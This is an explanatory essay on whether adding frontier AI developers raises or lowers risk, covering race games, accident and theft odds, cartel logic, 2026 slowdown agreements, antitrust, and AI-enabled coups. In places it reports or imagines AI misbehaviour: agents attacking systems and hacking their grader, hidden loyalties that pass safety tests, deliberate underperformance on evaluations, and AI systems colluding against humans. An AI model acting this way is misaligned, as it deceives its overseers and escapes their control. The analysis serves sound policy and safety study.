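Adding a fourth company was associated with more Unsafe play, especially for GPT-5-nano, and adding a fifth with less. The difference between the two models was much larger than any difference between group sizes. If real companies behaved like these models, which companies enter would matter more than the number that enter.

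Pham and colleagues do not treat the table as a measure of the effect of group size, because the rewards changed with the number of companies. If every company plays Safe in a round, each earns 1 point in a race of two, a third of a point in a race of three and nothing in a race of four, and each loses 0.2 points in a race of five. A model that chooses Unsafe more often in a larger race may be reacting to these payoffs rather than to the number of rivals. The researchers also ran no matching set of races with two companies.

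Some of the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small one, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. The prompt also affected how the models played. When it described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker instead of a very cautious person, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, by contrast, measured willingness to take risks predicted almost nothing about how they played.

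Neither kind of player is a good substitute for a frontier developer. The people were paid volunteers, 44 percent of them from South Africa, who played about nine rounds and didn't have to answer to employees, investors or regulators. A company deliberates for months and can talk to its rivals, and its leaders may lose their jobs over a bad decision. Still, many volunteers responded to an Unsafe move with one of their own, even though they had little money at stake and no product to defend. The language models are better suited to studying the narrower question of how AI agents would behave if companies let them make such decisions. So far, that behavior depends mostly on the model and its instructions.

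## Accidents, stolen models and agreements to slow down

A new developer affects safety even if the others stay as careful as before. It is one more company that could cause an accident, have its model stolen or release something dangerous, and one more that would have to agree to an industry-wide slowdown.

### The arithmetic of accidents

Suppose each frontier project has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, an invented figure, and the projects fail independently of one another. All n of them avoid disaster with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is

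1 − 0.95ⁿ

or 14.3 percent for three projects and 26.5 percent for six. If the only thing that can go wrong is a flaw in a training method that everybody uses, the projects all fail together or not at all, and the chance stays at 5 percent however many there are. If about half of each project's risk comes from a shared flaw and the rest from its own blunders, the chance is 9.8 percent for three and 16.6 percent for six.

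The accidents of 2026 seem to have had both industry-wide and company-specific causes. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei adds that similar but milder incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which suggests a shared cause. But according to a New York Times report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks began. Executives at another company might have listened to those warnings.

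A small accident can also prevent a larger one by warning developers. Amodei wants all frontier developers to act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to them. With more projects, the first such warning probably comes sooner, but that doesn't help if the first accident is a catastrophe.

In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea of a fixed 5 percent risk. He thinks it is fundamentally wrong to compare building AI to rolling dice, because developers can change the odds, and he founded Anthropic in the belief that it could lower the risk from everybody's models as well as its own. If a fourth project joins the three and also has a 5 percent risk, its example has to cut the risk at each of the others from 5 to about 3.4 percent just to keep the total at 14.3 percent. If the newcomer's own risk is only 1 percent, it needs far less influence on its rivals, because cutting their risk to 4.7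 percent each is enough.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The same objection applies to the newcomer's 1 percent. Founders can easily believe their own project is five times as safe as the others, and nobody can measure whether it is.

### Stolen weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. Thieves can choose their target, so the risk of theft depends mostly on the security of the least protected developer whose model is worth stealing.

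If each developer's security rating is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the lowest of n ratings averages 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one developer, 0.25 for three and 0.14 for six. Adding a developer can lower the minimum but never raise it. A young company that is short-staffed and in a hurry is also likely to be less secure than average. Good security, like training, is largely a fixed cost that each new project has to pay again. A single project could concentrate its defences in one place, though a thief who got past them would have everything.

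The damage from stealing a model depends on how much more capable it is than the models anyone can download for free. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. A criminal or a government would therefore gain little by stealing a model of about the same strength. The valuable targets are models well ahead of the best open ones, including the leaders' unreleased models. A newcomer several months behind adds hardly any risk from theft, whereas one strong enough to act as a counterweight to Google or OpenAI adds another valuable target.

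### Deciding for everyone

One developer's decision to release a model can override everyone else's caution. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. Although everyone in the group means well, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and that person is probably too optimistic.

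The chance that someone wrongly releases a harmful model grows with the number of developers. Suppose several developers each have a similar model, and releasing it would have a value of −1 for the world. Each developer independently estimates this value with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if the estimate is above zero. A single developer wrongly releases the model 16 percent of the time. With three developers, the chance that at least one does so is 40 percent, and with six it is 65 percent.

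Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. To bring the risk with six developers back to 16 percent, each would have to release only if its estimate were above 0.9, which means the release would have to look almost as good as it is bad. Voting works better because the developers' errors partly cancel out. A majority of three would favour the harmful release only 7 percent of the time, less often than a single developer would. On this account, having several developers lowers the risk if they decide together but raises it if they decide separately.

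The same independence helps when a release would do good. If the release's value were +1 instead of −1, a lone developer would wrongly hold the model back 16 percent of the time, but three independent developers would all do so less than half a percent of the time. However, developers use many of the same tests, so they may make the same error, and in that case their number matters less.

The curse applies most clearly to open weights, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Developers also have motives besides the common good. A developer that needs attention or customers may release a model it suspects is harmful, and newcomers usually need both.

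### A safe system as protection

Having more independent projects raises the chance of an accident, but it also raises the chance that at least one system is safe. If each of three independent projects has a 50 percent chance of building a safe system, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one succeeds and the same chance that at least one fails. People could then use the safe system against the dangerous one. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. Even if people could no longer control a dangerous system by themselves, their help might decide a conflict between two systems of similar strength. They could also have AIs with unrelated designs check each other's work, since such systems are less likely to collude.

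Whether this outweighs the added danger depends on how often the defence works. Let p be each project's chance of building a dangerous system, and d the chance that the safe systems, if there are any, stop the dangerous ones. The chance of disaster with n projects is then

pⁿ + (1 − d) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ)

The first term covers the case in which every system is dangerous, and the second the case in which some are dangerous and some are safe. For several projects to be no more dangerous than one, d must be at least:

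| Each project's chance of failing | Two projects | Three projects | Six projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 65% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 27% |

The reply is therefore strongest for people who expect a single project to fail, because more attempts are then worth having even if the defence often fails. If a lone developer would probably get it right, five more mostly add danger, and the defence has to be very good to make up for it.

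The calculation also assumes that the projects are independent, but a newcomer that builds on another developer's open weights or outputs is not independent of that developer. The safe system must be about as strong as the dangerous one and have time to act. It may be able to repel a cyberattack that lasts for weeks, but if a dangerous system has already helped someone release a deadly virus, the safe one can only limit the damage.

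### Why more parties make agreement harder

The standard economic model of why agreements among rivals break down deals with price-fixing. In it, n firms share a market that yields a total profit of 1 per period. Each gets 1/n as long as all of them charge the agreed price. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, after which the agreement is dead and competition drives everyone's profit to zero. If δ is the weight a firm gives to next period's profit compared with this period's, keeping the agreement is worth

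(1/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(n(1 − δ))

and cheating is worth 1. A firm therefore keeps the agreement only if

δ ≥ (n − 1)/n

The minimum is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.83 for six. It rises because each added firm makes everyone's share smaller, while a firm that cheats still wins the whole market.

A period in this model is the time the others need to notice cheating and respond. Suppose a developer values profits a year from now at 72 percent of profits today, partly because the race might be over by then. If cheating takes a year to discover, no more than three developers can keep an agreement. If it takes a month, δ, the weight on profits one period later, is 0.973 and the limit is 37. Faster detection can make up for a large number of entrants. Amodei says embedding outside evaluators in every company is the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Without them,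 rivals can hardly see how fast a developer's research is going, which is much harder to observe than a price.

The comparison with prices breaks down when a cheater's advantage lasts. A firm that undercuts its rivals gains for one period, but a developer that secretly speeds up may keep part of its lead for good. If it can expect a fraction v of the industry's profits in every later period, the condition becomes

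δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n(1 − v))

| Developers | Minimum δ if the cheater's gain lasts one period | Minimum δ if the cheater keeps a fifth of later profits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.83 | impossible |

Since δ is always below 1, five or more developers cannot keep the agreement in the right-hand column, however quickly they detect cheating. Each gets a fifth of the profits or less under the agreement. A developer that cheats gets the whole market right away, and in every later period it gets at least as much as it would under the agreement.

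Other differences make a safety agreement easier to keep. A firm that breaks a price agreement risks only lower profits later, while a developer that breaks a safety agreement also raises the risk that its own people die in a catastrophe. However, that danger makes rivals' threats to retaliate by racing again less believable, because they would endanger themselves too. The most important difference is probably that courts punish price-fixing, so firms have to enforce their agreement themselves, whereas a government can turn a safety agreement into law and fine anyone who breaks it. The number of developers then matters much less, provided the law applies to all of them.

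### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios reported that they asked the American government to help create international tools for deliberately slowing AI development if it began to move beyond human control. Altman said OpenAI's researchers helped shape the text, and he wanted governments rather than any one company to hold such tools. The signers mentioned an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their signatures did not, however, bind the companies they worked for.

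That same month, however, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open-weight models, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that widely available AI protects against control by a few companies and governments. Google and OpenAI signed shortly before their leaders endorsed a slowdown, which open weights make harder to maintain.

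Amodei published his plan on 12 September. He had become convinced that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that safety work needed time to catch up. The first step is the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to on its own. The second is for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law requires it. The third is for those governments to try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day.

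Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. If every developer slows down in proportion, the leader stays ahead. The leader therefore has a selfish reason to propose a slowdown and latecomers have a selfish reason to refuse, though the proposal may still be right.

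Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a body to set safety standards. In July, Hassabis had proposed one that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that a draft executive order for such a body failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, and that the three companies decided in September to go ahead without government oversight. The body, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting and certify outside auditors, but nobody has explained how it would enforce its decisions.

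The companies' model for an AI standards body is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on behalf of the industry. FINRA can fine or expel its members. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join, so a newcomer has to accept FINRA's rules before opening. Without a similar law, an AI standards body would have power only over companies that chose to join.

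The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each of the six companies that signed agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord has no penalties, and the companies do not have to publish the auditors' findings. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

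The accord also places no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. In his model, even if the audits led three racing developers to spend five times as much on safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because the developers would also do capability research faster. Adding a common limit on speed would lower the probability to 4 percent.

### Who stayed outside

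| Proposal | Who took part | Who did not | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition, July | Over 1,200 employees of frontier developers | The companies themselves | Governments would prepare the tools for one |
| Amodei's plan, September | Anthropic, with public support from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX | Chinese developers, until the third step | Proposed but not agreed |
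| Standards body, planned | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Meta, xAI, smaller and Chinese developers | None reported |
| White House accord, September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Amazon, Microsoft, newcomers, Chinese developers | None |

An outsider cannot do much to undo the accord, because the signatories gave up so little. They can keep auditing their own models whatever anyone else does, at the price of some money and time. A real limit on speed would be more fragile. Suppose the leading developers slow down and an outsider does not. Let L be their lead in time over the outsider, and h the share of the outsider's progress that is its own, with the rest keeping pace with whatever the leaders do. By the time the outsider draws level, the leaders will have delayed their own progress by

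L/h

compared with their usual pace, whether they slowed a lot for a short time or a little for a long time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in early December. If Moonshot's progress is all its own, the leaders can delay by about three months before it catches up. If half of it comes from copying them, they can delay by six months, and if three quarters does, by a year.

Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two". An agreement among American developers alone would achieve that only if Chinese progress depended heavily on American progress, or if the American developers' unreleased models gave them a much longer lead than public scores suggest. He also wants tighter controls on chips and distillation, which would slow developers outside the agreement. The leaders would not have to speed up again as soon as a rival caught up, but under its own policy Anthropic promises to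 delay only while it is ahead.

Most new American companies are much too small to catch up in this way. A slowdown would make entry easier for them, though, because the leading companies would advance more slowly, much as a cartel's high prices attract new sellers. Researchers who disagreed with the slowdown might also leave to work for companies that had not signed the agreement. Entrants that appeared for either reason would probably not join it voluntarily.

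Entry has also made agreement harder in a more basic way, because each new company can veto a deal. When Google was the only serious contender, it could have slowed down without asking any other company, though it is far from certain that it would have. But new companies can also bring new ideas for an agreement. Anthropic, itself a late entrant, proposed embedded evaluators and a speed limit.

### The antitrust dispute

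Developers that want to slow down together also risk breaking competition law. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the four companies agreed to slow down, mostly on the day Amodei published his essay, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. Huamani adds that they trace the coordination to the July petition.

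The plaintiffs object to collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut." They accept companies slowing down individually or asking the government for rules or an exemption. As the plaintiffs read the law, companies that want to slow down without the government's help must each do so alone, but the employees who signed the petition had said that competition kept companies from doing this.

The companies also probably didn't agree on anything. Courts generally require proof of an agreement, because rivals that independently reach the same decision don't break the law. On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, which helps the plaintiffs somewhat. But in November Anthropic and OpenAI released record-setting models within about a week of each other, which is hard to reconcile with a working agreement to hold back.

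Experts and officials disagree about how much cooperation antitrust law allows. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that some lawyers would treat a coordinated pause as an illegal restriction of output. Others think existing guidance is enough, since companies may already share information about cyberattacks. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, did not expect to need one and pointed to airlines, which may exchange sensitive information for safety reasons. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July would exempt cooperation on safety.

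Gan notes that the Justice Department judges joint work on standards by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits instead of treating the agreement as automatically illegal. A standards body would probably fare better under that test than an agreement to delay products.

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, called the leading companies' plans "a cartel by another name" and accused them of wanting to dictate the rules for everyone else. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, since regulation can keep out new competitors. Their suspicion is reasonable. Rules that bind newcomers make it harder to enter the market, and established companies that write those rules can make it harder than safety requires. But if an agreement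 doesn't bind newcomers, they could overtake the companies that follow it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require only the top developers to admit independent auditors. That would spare start-ups the expense, but a newcomer could train its models without an outside audit until it became a top developer.

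## Competing projects as a check on political power

OpenAI's founders worried more about a dictatorship under whoever built AGI first than about market shares, and they hoped that other developers of similar strength could prevent it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a lead in AI could turn into control of a country, even an established democracy. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

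### From a lead in AI to control of a state

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or go on strike. AI that did their jobs would end this dependence. Replacing part of an army could be enough for a coup, because small forces can seize power if the rest of the army stands aside. Davidson and colleagues cite coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and only ten in Ghana.

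The head of a leading developer might replace most of his researchers with AI systems that obey him, then order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would appear to serve its users but take his side when he asked, and it would build the same loyalty into its successor. Military contractors could eventually use the company's models to design and run drones and robots, which would pass every safety test and follow their official orders until he told them not to. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, although in 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought such deception was still basic and easy to discover.

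A head of state could seize power more directly because, as commander of the armed forces, he can insist that military AI obey him. In a crisis, the army may deploy it before anyone has decided how it should respond to illegal orders. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could take over military systems that others built. AI could also help an elected leader gradually weaken the courts and the opposition by providing better propaganda and legal advice than they have.

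### What rivals can do

Most of these plans require AI that nobody else can match. If another developer has a comparable model, customers who distrust the first one can switch. Armed forces can buy from several suppliers so that no single hidden loyalty controls all their weapons, but this protection fails if the suppliers all use the same developer's AI to design them.

Staff can also leave if they have somewhere else to work. But the freedom to leave can protect a leader from the board that is supposed to supervise him. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used the threat of resigning to bring back Sam Altman after the board fired him. This freedom will matter less as AI does more of the research, because a chief executive who needs few researchers loses little when they resign.

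Rivals also have people and models that could find a hidden loyalty, and a commercial reason to publicise it. A sole project with a large lead would have to audit itself, perhaps using AI systems that share the loyalty they are looking for. With several projects, a government could use one developer's systems to monitor another's.

However, a competitor can usually test only the public version of a model. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the model's internals, its training data and ideally the training code, which no company would willingly show a rival. So competition creates people who could audit a model, but it doesn't give them the access they need. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit may be more useful, especially if they can use a rival's AI for the audit.

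Competition can make a coup easier. An army that fears a foreign power will automate first may deploy AI with fewer safeguards. Davidson and colleagues consider the risk of a coup serious even when several companies are about equally strong, but considerably higher when there is only one.

### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson examined proposals to centralise AI development, either by merging the Western projects or by closing all but the leading one. By "Western" they mostly mean American. They compared a single project with several on four counts:

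| Issue | Effect of having one project | Main uncertainties |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | Less | Regulation might also restrain several projects, and rivals may compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Unclear | Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead, but China might centralise too |
| Power concentration | More | A well-designed project could include checks, and power might concentrate anyway |
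| Security against theft | Unclear | One project has less to protect and more help from government, but attracts more serious attacks |

A longer lead over China could make the race safer, because the United States could slow down when AI became most dangerous without falling behind. Pooling all American chips in a single project should lengthen the lead. But that project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas, and China might respond by stealing more AI technology or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had centralised AI to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause, even with a large lead.

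The effect on power is easier to predict. Competing companies sell their best products widely because they would otherwise lose customers, while a single project could keep its strongest models for itself. A single project would also work more closely with the government, because a president can supervise one project more closely than five. To limit the project's power, a government could require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models, or forbid it to lobby and buy advertising. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last, because they would depend on policy, whereas competing companies have to win customers to survive.

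They tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They write that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good. They also think that how well a government designs either arrangement matters more than which one it chooses.

They compare one project with several, so their argument supports adding a second or third developer more strongly than adding a sixth. The first rival gives customers an alternative and a source of independent experts. Later rivals mostly provide more of the same, unless the earlier ones fall behind or start working together.

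### What the critics put first

The main objection in the online replies was that Hadshar and Davidson give too little weight to loss of control over AI, since it hardly matters how many people share formal authority over the strongest systems if nobody can control them. Hadshar and Davidson had put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, and had not modelled the trade-off between that risk and the risk of a coup.

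Whether centralising AI development reduces overall risk depends on how likely an AI takeover is to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that centralising would cut the risk of a takeover by a quarter and raise the risk of a coup by five percentage points, and that both disasters are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 8 percent, centralising removes two points of takeover risk and adds five of coup risk, so overall risk rises. If it starts at 40 percent, centralising removes ten points and adds five, so overall risk falls.

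The danger of a coup also overlaps with that of an AI takeover. A usurper who replaces people with AI removes the people who might have noticed that the AI was pursuing goals of its own. Davidson and colleagues expect that a coup using such AI could succeed until the AI took power for itself. Preventing coups would therefore remove one route to an AI takeover, though not the main one if a developer can lose control of its AI without any usurper.

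Another critic thought the most important omission was that centralising would slow AI down a great deal, giving researchers more time to make it safe. He pointed to nuclear fusion, where, on his account, supporters of one reactor design won most of the government money for decades and other designs went unexplored. One of the authors replied that a slowdown through bureaucracy would also hamper the work that needed doing quickly and well. They disagree partly about what a centralised project would be like. The Manhattan Project was centralised and fast, but hardly anyone in the West had been working on an atomic bomb before it began.

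One critic argued that more projects would weaken security, because thieves could target the least protected developer and more people would be in a position to leak. This objection seems right about criminals and small states. But China might be able to steal from a single well-guarded project too, and would have more reason to try. Others objected to the people likely to run a single project, since the government of the day would choose its head and might choose someone unsuitable.

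### How large a lead makes rivals useless

A rival far enough behind cannot audit the leader's models, replace them or defend anyone against them. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) disputes the hopeful view that if progress is continuous and spread among many projects, some will always be only slightly weaker than the leader, and coalitions of them will offset its advantage. It argues that continuous progress can still produce a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take over the world.

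He argued against this view from history. For much of the past, a 30-year technological lead was probably not enough to conquer the world, but since the Industrial Revolution it plausibly has been. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. In early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was 93 days behind, or about 0.25 years, just under the lower figure.

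Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. Two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart move farther apart as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, which stands for ideas that everyone can use, the lead in seconds shrinks. A developer that finds only a tenth of its new ideas itself will therefore have trouble staying three years ahead when everyone is speeding up.

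A short calculation puts these effects together. Suppose the leader is L months ahead when AI takes over its research and makes its progress m times as fast. Rivals gain a share s of this extra speed, through publications, leaks and the use of the leader's models. By the time they automate their own research, the leader is ahead by

mL / (1 + s(m − 1))

months of progress at the old pace. Davidson has estimated a 40 percent chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. That would make m equal to 9. The gap after four months would be like the one between ChatGPT and GPT-2, a model from 2019 that could write passable paragraphs and not much else.

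If AI makes the leading project's research nine times as fast (m = 9), a three-month lead grows to 27 months of ordinary progress when rivals get none of the extra speed. The lead is 5.4 months if rivals get half of the extra speed, and 3.3 months if they get 90 percent. If AI does not speed up research at all, the lead stays at three months.

To judge whether such a gap is too large, one can compare the leader with all its rivals together. Forethought cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third each year. A leader whose methods are G years ahead can therefore do as much with one chip as its rivals can with 3^G. If it has a share c of the industry's computing power, it outweighs everyone else combined when

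c × 3^G > 1 − c

| Leader's share of computing power | Lead needed at the usual pace | Lead needed at nine times the pace, if rivals gain none of the extra speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 months | 2.7 months |
| 25% | 12 months | 1.3 months |
| 40% | 4.4 months | about two weeks |

At the usual pace of progress, developers a few months behind are still a real check on a leader with a quarter of the chips. If progress is nine times as fast, a three-month lead makes them nearly useless as a check unless they gain at least 16 percent of the extra speed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* likewise associates rapid, software-driven acceleration with a higher risk that one government or developer gains a decisive advantage.

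The table also shows that an entrant can help without having one of the best models. If it adds enough chips of its own to lower the leader's share from 40 to 25 percent, the lead needed at the usual pace rises from 4.4 to 12 months. An entrant that rents its chips to the leader, as SpaceX has done, has the opposite effect.

Taking over a country could require a larger or smaller lead than outweighing the rest of the industry. It could require a larger one because a state has police, courts and an army, which no developer has yet. But a usurper who acts by surprise does not need to outweigh everybody, and rivals would have to notice the danger and agree to act together. Kokotajlo imagines a company using its technology to gain control of the American government through lobbying and activism, and does not expect it to fight the government. This route might take a smaller lead and attract less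 attention than fighting.

### Models that only insiders can use

So far there is little public evidence of an acceleration on this scale, or of a wide gap among the best American developers. But a company insider who wanted to seize power would probably use models the company had not released.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside both companies. They described the companies' stronger internal models as hard, perhaps impossible, to contain in tests. The article reports that staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally, and that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

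Because both companies have such models, each may still be a check on the other. Smaller developers, auditors and most of the government are in a much weaker position. Davidson and colleagues consider this kind of exclusive access dangerous, because an executive might use a model that hardly anyone outside the company has seen. The executive might even have it do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

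The two companies have good reasons for caution, since releasing a model that nobody can control would be reckless. But a model that is too dangerous to release can also be too dangerous for only a few executives to have. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Davidson and colleagues recommend that if a developer cannot release a capability, it should still give access to its board, many of its employees, auditors and several branches of government. That would preserve some of the check that competition provides.

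### One owner or one government

A new developer under one person's control can still restrain the others by hiring their staff, exposing their misconduct and offering their customers an alternative. But it adds one more person who could attempt to seize power. Suppose three developers each have a leader with the same small chance of trying. A fourth such leader raises the expected number of attempts by a third, so the new developer reduces the danger only if it cuts each attempt's chance of success by more than a quarter. If the new leader is twice as likely to try as each of the others, that chance has to fall by more than 40 percent.

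A developer's value as a check on political power therefore depends partly on how it divides control internally. Anthropic's chief executive answers to a largely independent board, but the board can restrain him only if it finds out what he is doing with the strongest models.

Rival companies are a weaker check on a head of state. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all answer to the same American government, which can demand access on national security grounds, buy from whichever company is most willing and threaten those that refuse. If each developer independently had a 30 percent chance of complying with an illegitimate order, going from three developers to four would raise the chance that at least one complies from 66 to 76 percent. It would also lower the chance that all of them comply from just under 3 percent to just under 1 percent.

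An additional developer makes abuse of power more likely if the president needs only one willing supplier, and less likely if he needs them all. A government can ensure that one compliant company is not enough by having the army buy from several developers and preventing any single official from commanding a large part of its AI. In practice, the companies' decisions would not be independent, because they would all face the same threat at once.

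Chinese developers are outside the American president's reach, but they answer to their own government. They may keep one state from dominating the other, but they do little to protect either country's citizens from their own rulers. A frightened government may also demand more power at home to compete abroad. Government-run projects would be even less independent of the state.

### Concentration in the name of safety

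In his essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the computer scientist and software entrepreneur Andy Konwinski accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But he objects to restricting the strongest systems to a few companies as a safety measure, because those companies would also decide who may do research at the frontier and what everyone else may know about it.

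Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which its AI could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski objects that the company thought it was entitled to make such a decision at all. The episode also suggests that rivals are a weaker check when they depend on the leader's tools, because the leader can secretly make those tools worse.

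Konwinski argues that safety comes from correcting errors, which requires many people who can look for them. He proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies and public funders would share computing power and strong models. He concedes that it would not match the largest developers' budgets. If AI research sped up sharply, it would probably fall too far behind to counterbalance them. But it could train experts who could audit the leading developers without depending on them for a job. That may be more useful than another company with the same investors and reasons for secrecy.

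People who favour fewer projects can reply that several powerful ones may collude. Two or three companies that dominate AI could divide markets, agree on what to tell the government or support the same politician. A new entrant makes collusion harder, but it also makes a safety agreement harder. Developers could also use meetings about coordinating a slowdown to collude, so outsiders have good reason to want governments or independent observers to attend.

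Competing projects may also attack each other. A leader with superior hacking tools could sabotage its competitors' training runs or, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, plant a secret loyalty in their models. Competitors who expected this might strike first, while they still could. Buying an army's weapons from several developers could split the army instead of protecting the country if the weapons had conflicting secret loyalties.

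In the discussion below his review, Kokotajlo describes a form of collusion that none of the companies would have chosen, in which powerful AI systems from different developers decide it is time to defect and form a coalition against the humans. In that case, three companies whose models share the same training methods and flaws would be little better protected than one.

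## Public and multinational projects

OpenAI might have become a public project. Altman said in 2021 that it had asked the public sector for money before turning to investors, but "there was no interest." Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) repeat the remark in *Airbus for AI*, which proposes that governments build frontier models together.

Governments are now more interested in public and multinational projects, mostly because they don't want to depend on foreign companies. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, over domestic cybersecurity worries. Allied countries lost access too, and Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* (2026) that Washington had not seriously considered the effect on them. The ban was temporary, but it showed how easily the US could cut off access again.

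A project that does not need to make a profit can in principle go slowly. In the fixed-pool model, a cautious public project can even lead private developers to slow down. Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy says that Switzerland is "advancing a similar model". For this approach to work in practice, the project has to be close enough to the frontier for private developers to care what it does, and it has to stay cautious even if politicians want it to win. It also should not take chips and researchers from developers that are more careful than the rest.

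### National models

The Swiss model is Apertus, which two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released in September 2025. Its developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The telecommunications company Swisscom (2025) and the board that oversees the universities help pay for it, and CSCS has provided over 10 million GPU hours (hours of work by one chip) for Apertus and related research. Those hours are worth about $15 million at the $1.50 an hour that Tan and colleagues assume.

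Training Apertus used up to 4,096 chips at once, according to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*. Running continuously, that many chips would take 102 days to reach 10 million chip-hours. The 325,000 chips that Anthropic was renting from SpaceX by June would take about 31 hours.

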